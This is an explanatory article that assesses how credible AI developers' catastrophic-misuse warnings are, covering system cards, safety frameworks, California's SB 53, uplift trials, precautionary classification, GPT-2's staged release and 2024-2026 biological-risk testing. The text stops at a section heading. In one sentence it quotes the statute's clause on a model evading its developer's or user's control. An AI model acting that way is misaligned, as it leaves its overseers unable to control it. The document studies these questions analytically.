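# AI developers' public warnings about catastrophic misuse: how far they can be believed and how they are read

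## What developers publish about catastrophic misuse, and what would make a warning credible

Companies that build large AI models publish warnings that people could use those models to do great harm. The best-known warnings come from Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. These companies write most about cyberattacks and about biological and chemical weapons. Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause mass casualties or very large damage, chiefly by these means. The term excludes accidents and harm that an AI system causes without anyone asking it to.

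A developer's warnings about catastrophic misuse are hard to interpret because the company knows its model better than anyone outside, earns money from it, and chooses which evidence to release. A company that calls its own product dangerous may be right, sincerely mistaken, cautious, or advertising, and the wording can be the same in each case. To tell these apart, readers need some knowledge of the documents, the kinds of claims in them, and what the company would have written if its model were harmless.

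### The documents and who writes them

Most warnings first appear in a system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to report its tests, the risks it found and its safeguards. Safeguards are measures against misuse, such as refusals, filters, account monitoring and restricted access. Some companies call the document a model card or model report. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) traces the form to a proposal for a short information sheet about a trained model. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude 4 is 124 pages long.

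The tests in a system card usually refer to a safety framework, a policy in which the developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. These frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets two. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have followed.

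A risk report gives the developer's overall assessment of the danger from its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective July 8, 2026) has separate rules for publishing these reports, redacting them and sending them to outside reviewers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. A threat report describes real attempts to misuse a developer's models that the developer says it detected. A company that offers shares to the public must also describe its risk factors, the dangers to its business, in a securities filing.

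Company staff write all of these documents, sometimes with outside testers, whose role is often unclear. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that system cards frequently mention third-party evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about their methods. Most evaluation reports also omit the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access to the model, according to *Audit Cards* (2025). Outsiders can compare a framework with the company's later conduct and run public benchmarks on released models. The company generally keeps to itself the private tests, the versions of the model without safeguards and the account logs behind a threat report.

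California now requires part of this disclosure. Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, requires companies that develop the largest models and have revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the extent of outside involvement, which can be part of a system card. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but allows redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The company must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Companies submit assessments of risk from their internal use of models to a state office in confidence, and these are exempt from public-records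 requests.

### What the law counts as catastrophic

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

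On a plain reading, the cyber clause seems not to cover a gang that directs every step of an attack and uses a model as an assistant, though developers warn about this sort of misuse. The loss-of-control clause, by contrast, covers harm that no person intended.

The statute also excludes risk from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion reflects the concept of uplift, which is central to the subject. Uplift is how much more a person achieves at a harmful task with the model than with other available tools, such as internet search. A model that only repeats dangerous information from a textbook gives little uplift.

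The figures are a drafting choice. California's law sets the threshold at more than 50 people, while the Assembly's analysis of an earlier draft has more than 100. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, catastrophic risk began at "hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage" or the severe harm or death of many people. That financial threshold is at least a hundred times California's. Two companies can therefore use "catastrophic" to mean very different events. The law may make companies' definitions more alike. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with frontier safety laws in view, refers to "foreseeable and material risks" from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of its models, which is close to the statute's wording.

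### Four kinds of claim

A warning may contain a measured capability, a conditional risk, a forecast or a report of an event, and each needs its own test.

A measured capability is a test result, such as the share of questions a model answered correctly. Anyone with the questions, the model and the procedure can repeat the measurement, but small choices in the procedure greatly affect the result. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting problems from the biosecurity group SecureBio, the same as the older o1. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, pointed out that OpenAI had used an easier format, in which the model picks a single answer. When SecureBio required the full set of correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, an improvement that the easier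 format had hidden.

Test results depend as much on the testers' effort as on the test's format. Testers have to draw out a model's best performance by giving it suitable tools and enough attempts, a process they call elicitation. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, by a critic who tracks company safety practices, reports that when outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta was right that the model lacked dangerous cyber abilities, but wrong that its tests had shown this. A test score is therefore a lower bound on ability, and Collman, Rogero and Brewer make this point against several companies in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*.

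Developers describe conditional risks with "could" or "cannot rule out". For example, a model could help a novice make a pathogen if the novice is determined and has a laboratory, and the safeguards fail. No single observation can settle such a claim, but readers can ask what result would have led the company to the opposite conclusion, and whether it wrote that down before it ran the tests. The most direct evidence is an uplift trial, in which some volunteers attempt a stand-in for the harmful task with the model and others attempt it with the internet alone. But Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, note that the existing trials were often text-based, so they missed hands-on laboratory skills, and that they barely tested whether an attacker could get access to a laboratory.

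A forecast needs a deadline, an outcome that both sides would recognise and preferably a probability. Many have none of these. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that if a large number of malicious people gain an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it" (quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*). Because the prediction has no date, a year without such an attack doesn't count against it. Collman and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is far more pessimistic about AI than the companies are, found that none of the five frameworks they reviewed included any provision for estimating probabilities. They contrast this with NASA, which frequently publishes numerical estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure.

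Reports of events, such as a break-in that attackers carried out with a model's help, are in principle the easiest to corroborate, because victims, police and security firms have their own evidence of what happened. They can check the developer's account against that evidence if it includes named targets, dates and technical details. If the developer withholds those details, readers have only its word for what its logs contain.

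In practice, a warning combines several of these. Samadi describes the usual chain: a benchmark score suggests a capability, the capability matters for an imagined attack, the attack justifies a threshold, the threshold triggers a safeguard, and the safeguard supports the decision to release. Each step adds uncertainty. Even if the score is reliable, everything that makes it alarming is a judgement.

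### "Cannot rule out"

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3) protections, which it designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. It wrote that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible", but did not say that the model had crossed that threshold. This is precautionary classification, in which a company treats a model as past a threshold because it cannot rule that out, even though tests have not shown it.

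Samadi credits the Claude 4 card for setting out the logic openly. Some results would rule the danger out, some would rule it in, and Anthropic applies the protections anyway when results fall in between. This middle zone grows as models improve. Ho and Berg explain that this happens because a low score on a biology benchmark is good evidence that a model adds little danger, but a high score is ambiguous, since answering written questions is very different from growing a virus. By mid-2025 models had reached the ceiling of most public biology benchmarks, so those tests could no longer rule out danger, and there were no new tests that could show a model was dangerous.

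A precautionary classification is very hard to prove wrong, because it describes what the company knows more than it describes the model. If no attack follows, perhaps the safeguards worked, perhaps nobody tried, or perhaps the model was never much use to an attacker. A laboratory trial would help but would not be decisive. Ho and Berg observe that it might overstate uplift if the organisers supply equipment that a real attacker would lack, or understate it if the trial is much shorter than a determined attacker's campaign. The best way to refute the classification would be to show that the company already had good enough evidence to rule out the risk.

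None of this makes the practice unreasonable. Ho and Berg examined eight developers' biological testing and concluded that it gave no strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to make bioweapons, but still judged Anthropic largely justified in its precaution. Safeguards can be sensible even when the danger is unlikely, so a developer's decision to add them is poor evidence that the danger is real. Journalists who turn "cannot rule out" into "can" report a decision about safeguards as if it were a finding about the model.

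### What the cards leave out

Several groups have systematically reviewed the published documents, and their complaints overlap. Reed and colleagues checked the model cards for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against a reporting standard called STREAM. They chose these cards because they were among the most detailed of their time. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues drew up the standard in consultation with 23 experts (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025). Of its 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more of the cards, and none of the cards met the other seven. No card gave a sample question from a benchmark, full details of elicitation, or concrete conditions that would have falsified its conclusions.

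That last omission is the most damaging, because a conclusion that no result could have changed does not depend on the results. AI Lab Watch gives examples from the same season. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, implying that they could not yet do so. But o3 had matched or beaten human experts on three of its four biology tests, and OpenAI did not explain why it judged the model to be still below that threshold. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human expert scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest.

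According to the Claude 4 system card, people with only the internet scored 25% in Anthropic's trial of AI help with acquiring bioweapons. The threshold for significant additional risk was a fivefold improvement, which would require a score of 125%. Ho and Berg could not tell whether such a score was possible, because the card did not give the range of the scale.

Companies have a fair reason to withhold some details, because a full description of a bioweapons test partly explains how to make bioweapons. McCaslin and colleagues accept this and propose that the developer show the sensitive parts to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the card. But disclosing the range of a scoring scale would not help a terrorist, and Ho and Berg doubt that safety explains all the gaps.

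Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, call the general pattern an "evidential inversion". In most of machine learning, the higher the stakes of a claim, the stronger the expectation that others can rerun the work. Their survey of AI safety claims found the reverse. Benchmark scores come with some of the test material, but summaries of expert testing on weapons almost never come with the protocol. The paper focuses mainly on reassuring claims, but readers are equally unable to rerun the tests when a company reports danger.

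The gap remains in the longer system cards of 2026. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by a centre at the Norwegian research institute Simula, reports that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest results and that Anthropic's card places some declines in safety under a reassuring headline. The reviewers found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, but credited Anthropic with disclosing more than either about comparisons with competitors' models.

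Developers' safety frameworks also score poorly. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores do not simply reflect an impossible standard. However, the scores measure only what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than it promises.

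### Sincerity, accuracy and the price of a warning

Much of the public argument confuses whether a company believes its warning with whether the warning is true.

A developer's motive for issuing a warning does not settle whether the warning is true. A company's biologists might see their model outscore virologists on written tests and publish a sincere warning that an amateur could now grow a dangerous virus, only for a laboratory trial to find that amateurs do no better with the model than with a search engine. A firm that sells network security might increase its sales by announcing a serious flaw that really does exist in widely used software. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* makes the related point that exaggerated performance claims need not be deliberate deception, because model performance is hard to know. *Against credulous AI hype* argues that Anthropic published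 claims about an unreleased model to build excitement before its share offering. If so, readers have a reason to want independent tests, but they still do not know what those tests will find.

Motive matters in a more limited way, through its effect on how often a company would warn when there was nothing to warn about. The numbers that follow are invented. An observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model seriously helps attackers. The company would issue a warning with probability 0.9 if the model does help them, and with probability 0.6 if it does not, perhaps because warnings attract attention, perhaps because its tests cannot clear a harmless model. It issues a warning. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is dangerous is now

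(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%.

The warning barely changes the observer's estimate, although the company nearly always warns when the danger is real. If warning instead cost the company something, such as months of lost sales, it would warn less often in both cases, say with probability 0.7 when the danger is real and 0.1 when the model is harmless. The same calculation then puts the probability of real danger, given a warning, at 0.14 / 0.22, or about 64%.

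| Invented figures | Cheap warning | Costly warning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a warning if the model seriously helps attackers | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Chance of a warning if it does not | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Belief before | 20% | 20% |
| Belief after a warning | 27% | 64% |
| Belief after no warning | 6% | 8% |

The ratio of the first two rows is what matters, and it is 1.5 in one case and 7 in the other. A costly signal is a statement or act that burdens someone who does not believe it more than someone who does, and so gives an observer more evidence than words alone. Holding back a finished product qualifies, but a developer loses nothing by holding back one that was not ready, which is what *Against credulous AI hype* suspects happened with the unreleased model.

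A warning that hurts the company issuing it is mainly evidence that the company is sincere, and a sincere company can still have poor tests. For example, an entirely honest company might warn about every dangerous model and, because it has no test to clear them, about six in ten harmless ones. Its warning would raise an observer's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to only 29%. Precautionary classifications are therefore weak evidence of danger. Better tests would raise that figure, and so would outside testers who were free to publish.

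People who study the documents disagree about whether companies understate or overstate the risk. Ho and Berg suggest that developers have reason to under-report biological risk, since a finding of danger brings extra safeguards and friction. Collman and colleagues go further and argue that an honest estimate would frighten off investors and invite regulators. The corporate scandals that McCaslin and colleagues cite as warnings, including Volkswagen's emissions tests and Merck's painkiller Vioxx, all involved concealed harm. If AI companies are under the same pressure, false alarms should be rare and a warning should carry a lot of weight. The hidden-motive reading, on which a company warns for its own advantage, implies the reverse. In the example, the two camps disagree about whether the figure in the second row is nearer 0.1 or 0.6.

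Promises about future conduct are weaker signals than they first appear, because companies can revise them. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had earlier said it would release nothing above "medium risk", would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy loosened what many readers had taken for a firm promise to stop. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this. SB 53 adds only a modest penalty. A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, as Stelling and colleagues note, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue at which the framework rules start to apply.

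## GPT-2 in 2019: a language model withheld over fears of misuse

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continues any text a user gives it, but withheld the full version because it feared people might use it to produce fake news and spam. Those harms fall well short of catastrophic misuse, but people who doubt later warnings often cite GPT-2 as the original false alarm. OpenAI released the full model nine months later, so observers could see what happened once anyone could use it, which is rarely possible when a developer keeps its safeguards in place.

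### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI trained GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists four malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, mass-producing abusive or fake social media posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages.

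OpenAI's evidence for its warning was thin by later standards. It published hand-picked samples and estimated that, on familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half of the model's attempts were reasonable. It also described training the model further on Amazon reviews to write reviews matching a chosen star rating. It disclosed failures, such as descriptions of fires burning under water. OpenAI warned that the model could be misused, but it reported no test of whether the text deceived anyone or would save a propagandist any work.

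OpenAI withheld the trained model, the training data and the training code. It released a technical paper, some code for generating text, and a version of the model less than a tenth the size. It called the decision an experiment and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, but intended the delay to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish. OpenAI promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months.

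### "Too dangerous to release"

The phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. It spread through headlines, starting the next day with Cockburn's (2019) *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* in the Independent. Lee (2019) was more careful in *This AI Fake Text May Be Too Dangerous*, written for BBC News the same day, which said the team was withholding the technology because it might be used for "malicious" purposes. By November it was standard to attribute the claim to OpenAI, as in The Verge's *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019).

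The phrase is a defensible summary of what OpenAI did, since the company held the model back because of possible harm. But it leaves out the company's doubt about its own decision, and it presents a worry about where the technology was heading as a judgment of one program. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review in February 2019 that the technology could serve disinformation or propaganda if it matured, which he thought would take "one or two years". According to The Week's *What makes OpenAI’s text robot ‘malicious’?*, he also said that OpenAI was not yet sounding the alarm and that its concern was what two or three more years of progress would bring.

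### Nine months of staged release

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, starting with the smallest, and studied each before releasing the next (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). It released the last on November 5 (Synced, 2019).

| 2019 | Parameters | Released alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
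| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, for research on detection |
| August | 774 million | A template contract for sharing models with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and some accounts still use those figures.

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Two researchers at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could. A student in Munich who had planned to do the same changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that secrecy was no longer workable because motivated people could rebuild the model. OpenAI therefore released GPT-2 in November partly because withholding it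 no longer achieved much, and not only because it had found the model harmless.

### What the studies found

OpenAI gave four research organisations access to the larger models and published detailed results from two of the four. The researchers worked outside the company but depended on it for access, and several became co-authors of its report.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of the civic-technology group Politiwatch tested whether readers believed text written by GPT-2. In their first study, they gave the model the opening of a New York Times story about a seized North Korean cargo ship, had it write continuations, and chose the most readable. In one group of readers, 72% judged these articles credible, compared with 83% for genuine Times articles.

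Kreps and McCain ran a second study without hand-picked stories, because the hand-picking had made the first result hard to apply to mass-produced propaganda. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, and a script removed advertisements and other stray text. For each model, 200 people recruited online read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant.

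Some readers suspected fake news, but none wrote that a machine had produced the story. Others noticed errors and explained them away because the story seemed plausible. The study did not measure whether the stories changed anyone's opinion, which matters more for propaganda than whether readers find them credible.

OpenAI cited the small gap between the two largest models as a reason to release the full one. That reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but OpenAI had already published the smaller of the two in August, and comparing each model in a staged release with the one before it can make every step look small.

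The second group, at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism, trained four copies of GPT-2 further on extremist writing, one each on white supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, jihadist and anarchist texts. The researchers had each copy complete the sentence "The greatest danger facing the world today is" and used word counts and topic clustering to check whether the results matched the source ideology. They mostly did, though the white supremacist copy once produced a call for the destruction of Christianity. The experiment showed that GPT-2 could produce recognisable propaganda, but not that extremists wanted such a tool or that its output was better than what they already wrote.

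GPT-2's output was harder to detect than OpenAI's test results suggested. The company's best detector identified text from the full model with about 95% accuracy, on a test set that was half human and half machine-written. Real websites are not so evenly mixed. If 100 of 10,000 articles were machine-written and the detector was right 95% of the time on both kinds, it would catch 95 of them but also wrongly flag 495 human-written articles. OpenAI estimated in August that a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. The Middlebury group also found that a detector from the Allen Institute for AI missed most text from the group's extremist copies, although it almost never mislabelled human writing.

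Throughout the nine months OpenAI also watched public forums where people had previously organised disinformation and harassment. It found talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical understanding, but no working code and no instances of misuse. The talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed it to the media attention that followed the February announcement, which would mean that publicity around the warning had drawn some of the interest OpenAI was worried about. In November the company reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It added that it could not be aware of every threat, and its report said that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

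### Publicity stunt or rehearsal

The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academic researchers on language processing had reacted mostly with hostility. They complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate media hype. The online magazine The Gradient published an open letter, *OpenAI*, asking the company to release the model. According to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, the letter argued that the model's importance outweighed the risks. These criticisms partly conflict, because withholding an unremarkable model would do little harm to research.

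One former OpenAI intern did think GPT-2 was special. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), the former intern recalled searching an earlier dialogue system's output in late 2016 for a single plausible sentence, and being shocked by GPT-2's story about English-speaking unicorns.

The best evidence for the charge that OpenAI was seeking publicity is that it gave selected news outlets a demonstration of the model while most researchers had only the small version. But OpenAI then reported back after six months as promised, paid for months of monitoring, and published results that made its own model look less threatening, all of which counts against the charge. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute and had adopted a staged release for its own text generator, Grover, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

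The main defence of the decision would hold even if GPT-2 were harmless. Clark told the same magazine that researchers would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes AI work, and that if none existed, "you have to generate" them. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply to the open letter, argued that developers should make a habit of weighing misuse before they publish. This is a sensible reason to practise, but it weakens the warning as evidence that GPT-2 was dangerous, because a company with this motive would hold back harmless models too.

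### Which predictions came true

OpenAI was right that other groups could rebuild GPT-2, which they did within about six months, and that people would find its text believable. It was wrong, or at least early, about who would use it. By November, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that threats from less skilled attackers were "not as immediate as we previously thought".

The company's monitoring could have missed a careful government or criminal group, so the lack of evidence of misuse does not rule out quiet use. It does make a large, visible wave of GPT-2 propaganda in 2019 very unlikely. The nine-month delay probably prevented little harm.

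The predictions about later models were more accurate. In 2021 researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology experimented with GPT-2 and its successor GPT-3, and warned that the technology could generate disinformation on a troubling scale. One of them told Breaking Defense (2021) that a small dataset and half an hour of training had been enough to imitate a New York Times writer. Clark's estimate of "one or two years" was not far off for the ability, though these were again experiments and not real campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues also expected that someone would eventually offer the public an easy way to produce synthetic text at scale, which they called a substantial threat, and OpenAI itself later did so with ChatGPT.

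Clark reviewed the forecasts in 2024, in an essay that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. He thought the kinds of misuse had been foreseeable, but not their timing, scale or severity. He called this "a big problem" for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policy. Clark was assessing his own forecasts, but the admission is damaging because a government deciding whether to act on a warning mainly needs to know when the harm will happen and how severe it will be.

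### How OpenAI and its critics retell it

OpenAI has since distanced itself from the decision. In 2025, its *How we think about safety and alignment* described the GPT-2 release as an example of "outsized caution" relative to the system's apparent power. It linked this caution to an old belief that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at all mental tasks) would arrive in one sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who worked on the release and later led policy research at the company, rejected this account. He said that no part of the decision rested on expecting a sudden jump, and that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its caution, as Nolan reported. The February 2019 announcement supports him on the main point, since it gives present and near-term misuse as the reason. But Clark's remarks about building up examples show that OpenAI also saw the decision as practice for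 more powerful AI.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that the company had been nervous about releasing GPT-2 because it was unsure of the effects on society, and that "in retrospect that was a misplaced worry". He credited the episode with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, its practice of releasing systems in steps and learning from their use. He described the original uncertainty accurately and did not claim that OpenAI had called the model too dangerous. His verdict covers only GPT-2, not the warning about its successors. OpenAI now defends frequent releases, so the verdict also suits the company.

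Other writers in 2026 are less exact. In April the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote in *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, published in The Straits Times, that OpenAI had said it would hold GPT-2 back "because it was too dangerous", and that after the release "nothing happened" except more curiosity about the company. Her first claim repeats the 2019 headlines. Her second is close to OpenAI's own finding, but she leaves out the limits of its monitoring. The same month, in *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release*, surprisetalk (2026) reposted a 2019 Slate article to the programmers' forum Hacker News, where a commenter listed GPT-2 first among the company's overhyped moments.

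The blogger thezvi draws the opposite lesson in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He argues that when a technology improves exponentially, anyone who waits for visible harm will respond too late, so a well-timed precaution will often look premature. This is a good argument for precautions as minor as a nine-month delay. Taken alone, however, it would excuse any false alarm, and it doesn't help readers decide which warnings to believe.

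Olson wanted to cast doubt on Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview, the model critics now most often compare with GPT-2. Yet she called Anthropic's evidence "unsettling" because Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems. The makers of those systems can check such flaws themselves, whereas in February 2019 OpenAI had only samples of prose and a guess about who might want to use such text.

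## Biological weapons: from possible help to declared thresholds, 2024 to 2026

Developers can't release a model and watch whether people use it to build biological weapons, as OpenAI could watch what people did with GPT-2, so they judge the danger from tests that stop far short of a weapon. In January 2024 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" to someone planning a biological attack. By June 2026 Anthropic was saying that one of its models, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The models improved a great deal between those dates, but there is still little evidence about what people can do with them in a laboratory.

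### OpenAI's early-warning study

OpenAI wanted a test that would signal when more caution was needed with a model. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early version with 100 participants. Half were biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly chose half of each group to use the internet alone and gave the rest GPT-4 as well. The experts given GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions.

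Each participant had up to five hours for five written tasks, one for each stage of making and using a biological weapon. Specialists at the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4. Experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher on accuracy than experts without it, and the difference for students was 0.25 points. Neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-4 also did not save participants time.

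OpenAI acknowledged that a study of this size could detect only very large effects, and that it did not know how large an effect would matter. The version of GPT-4 used in the study also had no web browsing or other tools. Incidentally, the study found that participants could find dangerous information through ordinary searches more easily than OpenAI had expected, which may help explain why access to the model produced only a small gain.

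The think tank RAND published a similar study the same month, in which teams wrote attack plans with or without a language model. It concluded that such models did not increase the risk of an attack. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought both organisations might have overstated their results, since RAND had tested only planning. The Independent went further in the headline of *ChatGPT creator building ‘early warning system’ for AI biological weapon*, which added that, according to OpenAI, this "probably won't happen", although OpenAI had called its result inconclusive and thought future systems might give attackers sizable help.

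### Two precautionary classifications in 2025

Sixteen months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. In its announcement, it wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them, and that its policy allowed it to "err on the side of caution". In a passage that Ho and Berg quote, it called the step "precautionary and provisional". It also said it might remove the protections if it later found that the model was below the threshold.

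Anthropic added classifiers, which are programs that scan questions and answers and block a narrow range of weapons-related material. They use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate scientists. Anthropic also put in place more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model. Its willingness to accept these moderate burdens is modest evidence that its warning was sincere.

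OpenAI took a similar step on July 17, 2025, with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. It treated the system as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that "we do not have definitive evidence" of this ability and that OpenAI has "chosen to take a precautionary approach". OpenAI used the same words for GPT-5 in August.

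OpenAI reasoned that small improvements add up. Its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of the threshold, and each new one was only slightly better than the last. Comparing each model only with its predecessor, as in the staged release of GPT-2, would miss the cumulative gain. The argument is sound, but it also means that OpenAI had no test result showing that this model was the one that crossed the threshold.

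Journalists often dropped the qualification. Fortune wrote that the "High" rating "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) was more careful in its text than in its headline. Even a close follower of the subject, commenting on the blog post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, was "slightly confused" about how reaching ASL-3 differs from being treated as if at ASL-3. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence and recommended that other developers do the same.

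### How a company reaches the judgement

Developers begin with cheap tests of knowledge, using written questions that software or experts can mark, and move towards slower tests with people. Next, the model attempts longer tasks by itself, using search and other tools. In expert red-teaming, specialists spend hours or days trying to get dangerous help from the model and report how useful it was. The most expensive tests are uplift trials. Finally, company staff weigh all the results and decide.

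In the Claude 4 system card Anthropic gave these results for Opus 4:

| Test | Level set in advance | Result for Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, like the previous model |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Matching or beating experts on more than 80% | Beat experts on 17 of 33 |
| Two long virology tasks, model working alone | Below 50% clears the model; above 80% counts as dangerous | 83% and 72%, over five attempts |
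| Expert red-teaming | None; the experts wrote a report | More risk at some stages, critical errors at others |
| Uplift trial | 2.8 times or less is acceptable; 5 times or more is significant added risk | 2.53 times |

The results were mixed. Opus 4 passed the danger level on one long task and fell between the two levels on the other. On the 33 weapons questions, it did slightly worse than the previous model, which had beaten the experts on 18 of them, though Anthropic considered the marking unreliable. No formula combines these results. Anthropic also wrote that it was not sure how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model.

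OpenAI's evidence for ChatGPT agent was also mixed, and it did not include an uplift trial. The system did no better than earlier models on a set of virology troubleshooting questions, though those models all already beat the average human score of 40%. It beat OpenAI's earlier models at finding and fixing errors in laboratory protocols but scored below the median expert's 42%. The clearest gain was in literature search. SecureBio chose ten very hard questions that depend on finding obscure publications. ChatGPT agent answered four, while o3 averaged 1.5.

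Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with a version of ChatGPT agent that did not refuse requests. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, and that inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement. The system also made mistakes that could waste months of work and thousands of dollars, even for a semi-experienced person. OpenAI defines "High" by the help a model gives to novices, but these opinions better support a warning about people with some training than one about novices.

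Uplift trials were rare in July 2025. That month the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers, listed one for Anthropic and none for the other six. OpenAI's study was by then a year and a half old and had tested a much weaker model.

### The trial behind the Opus 4 decision

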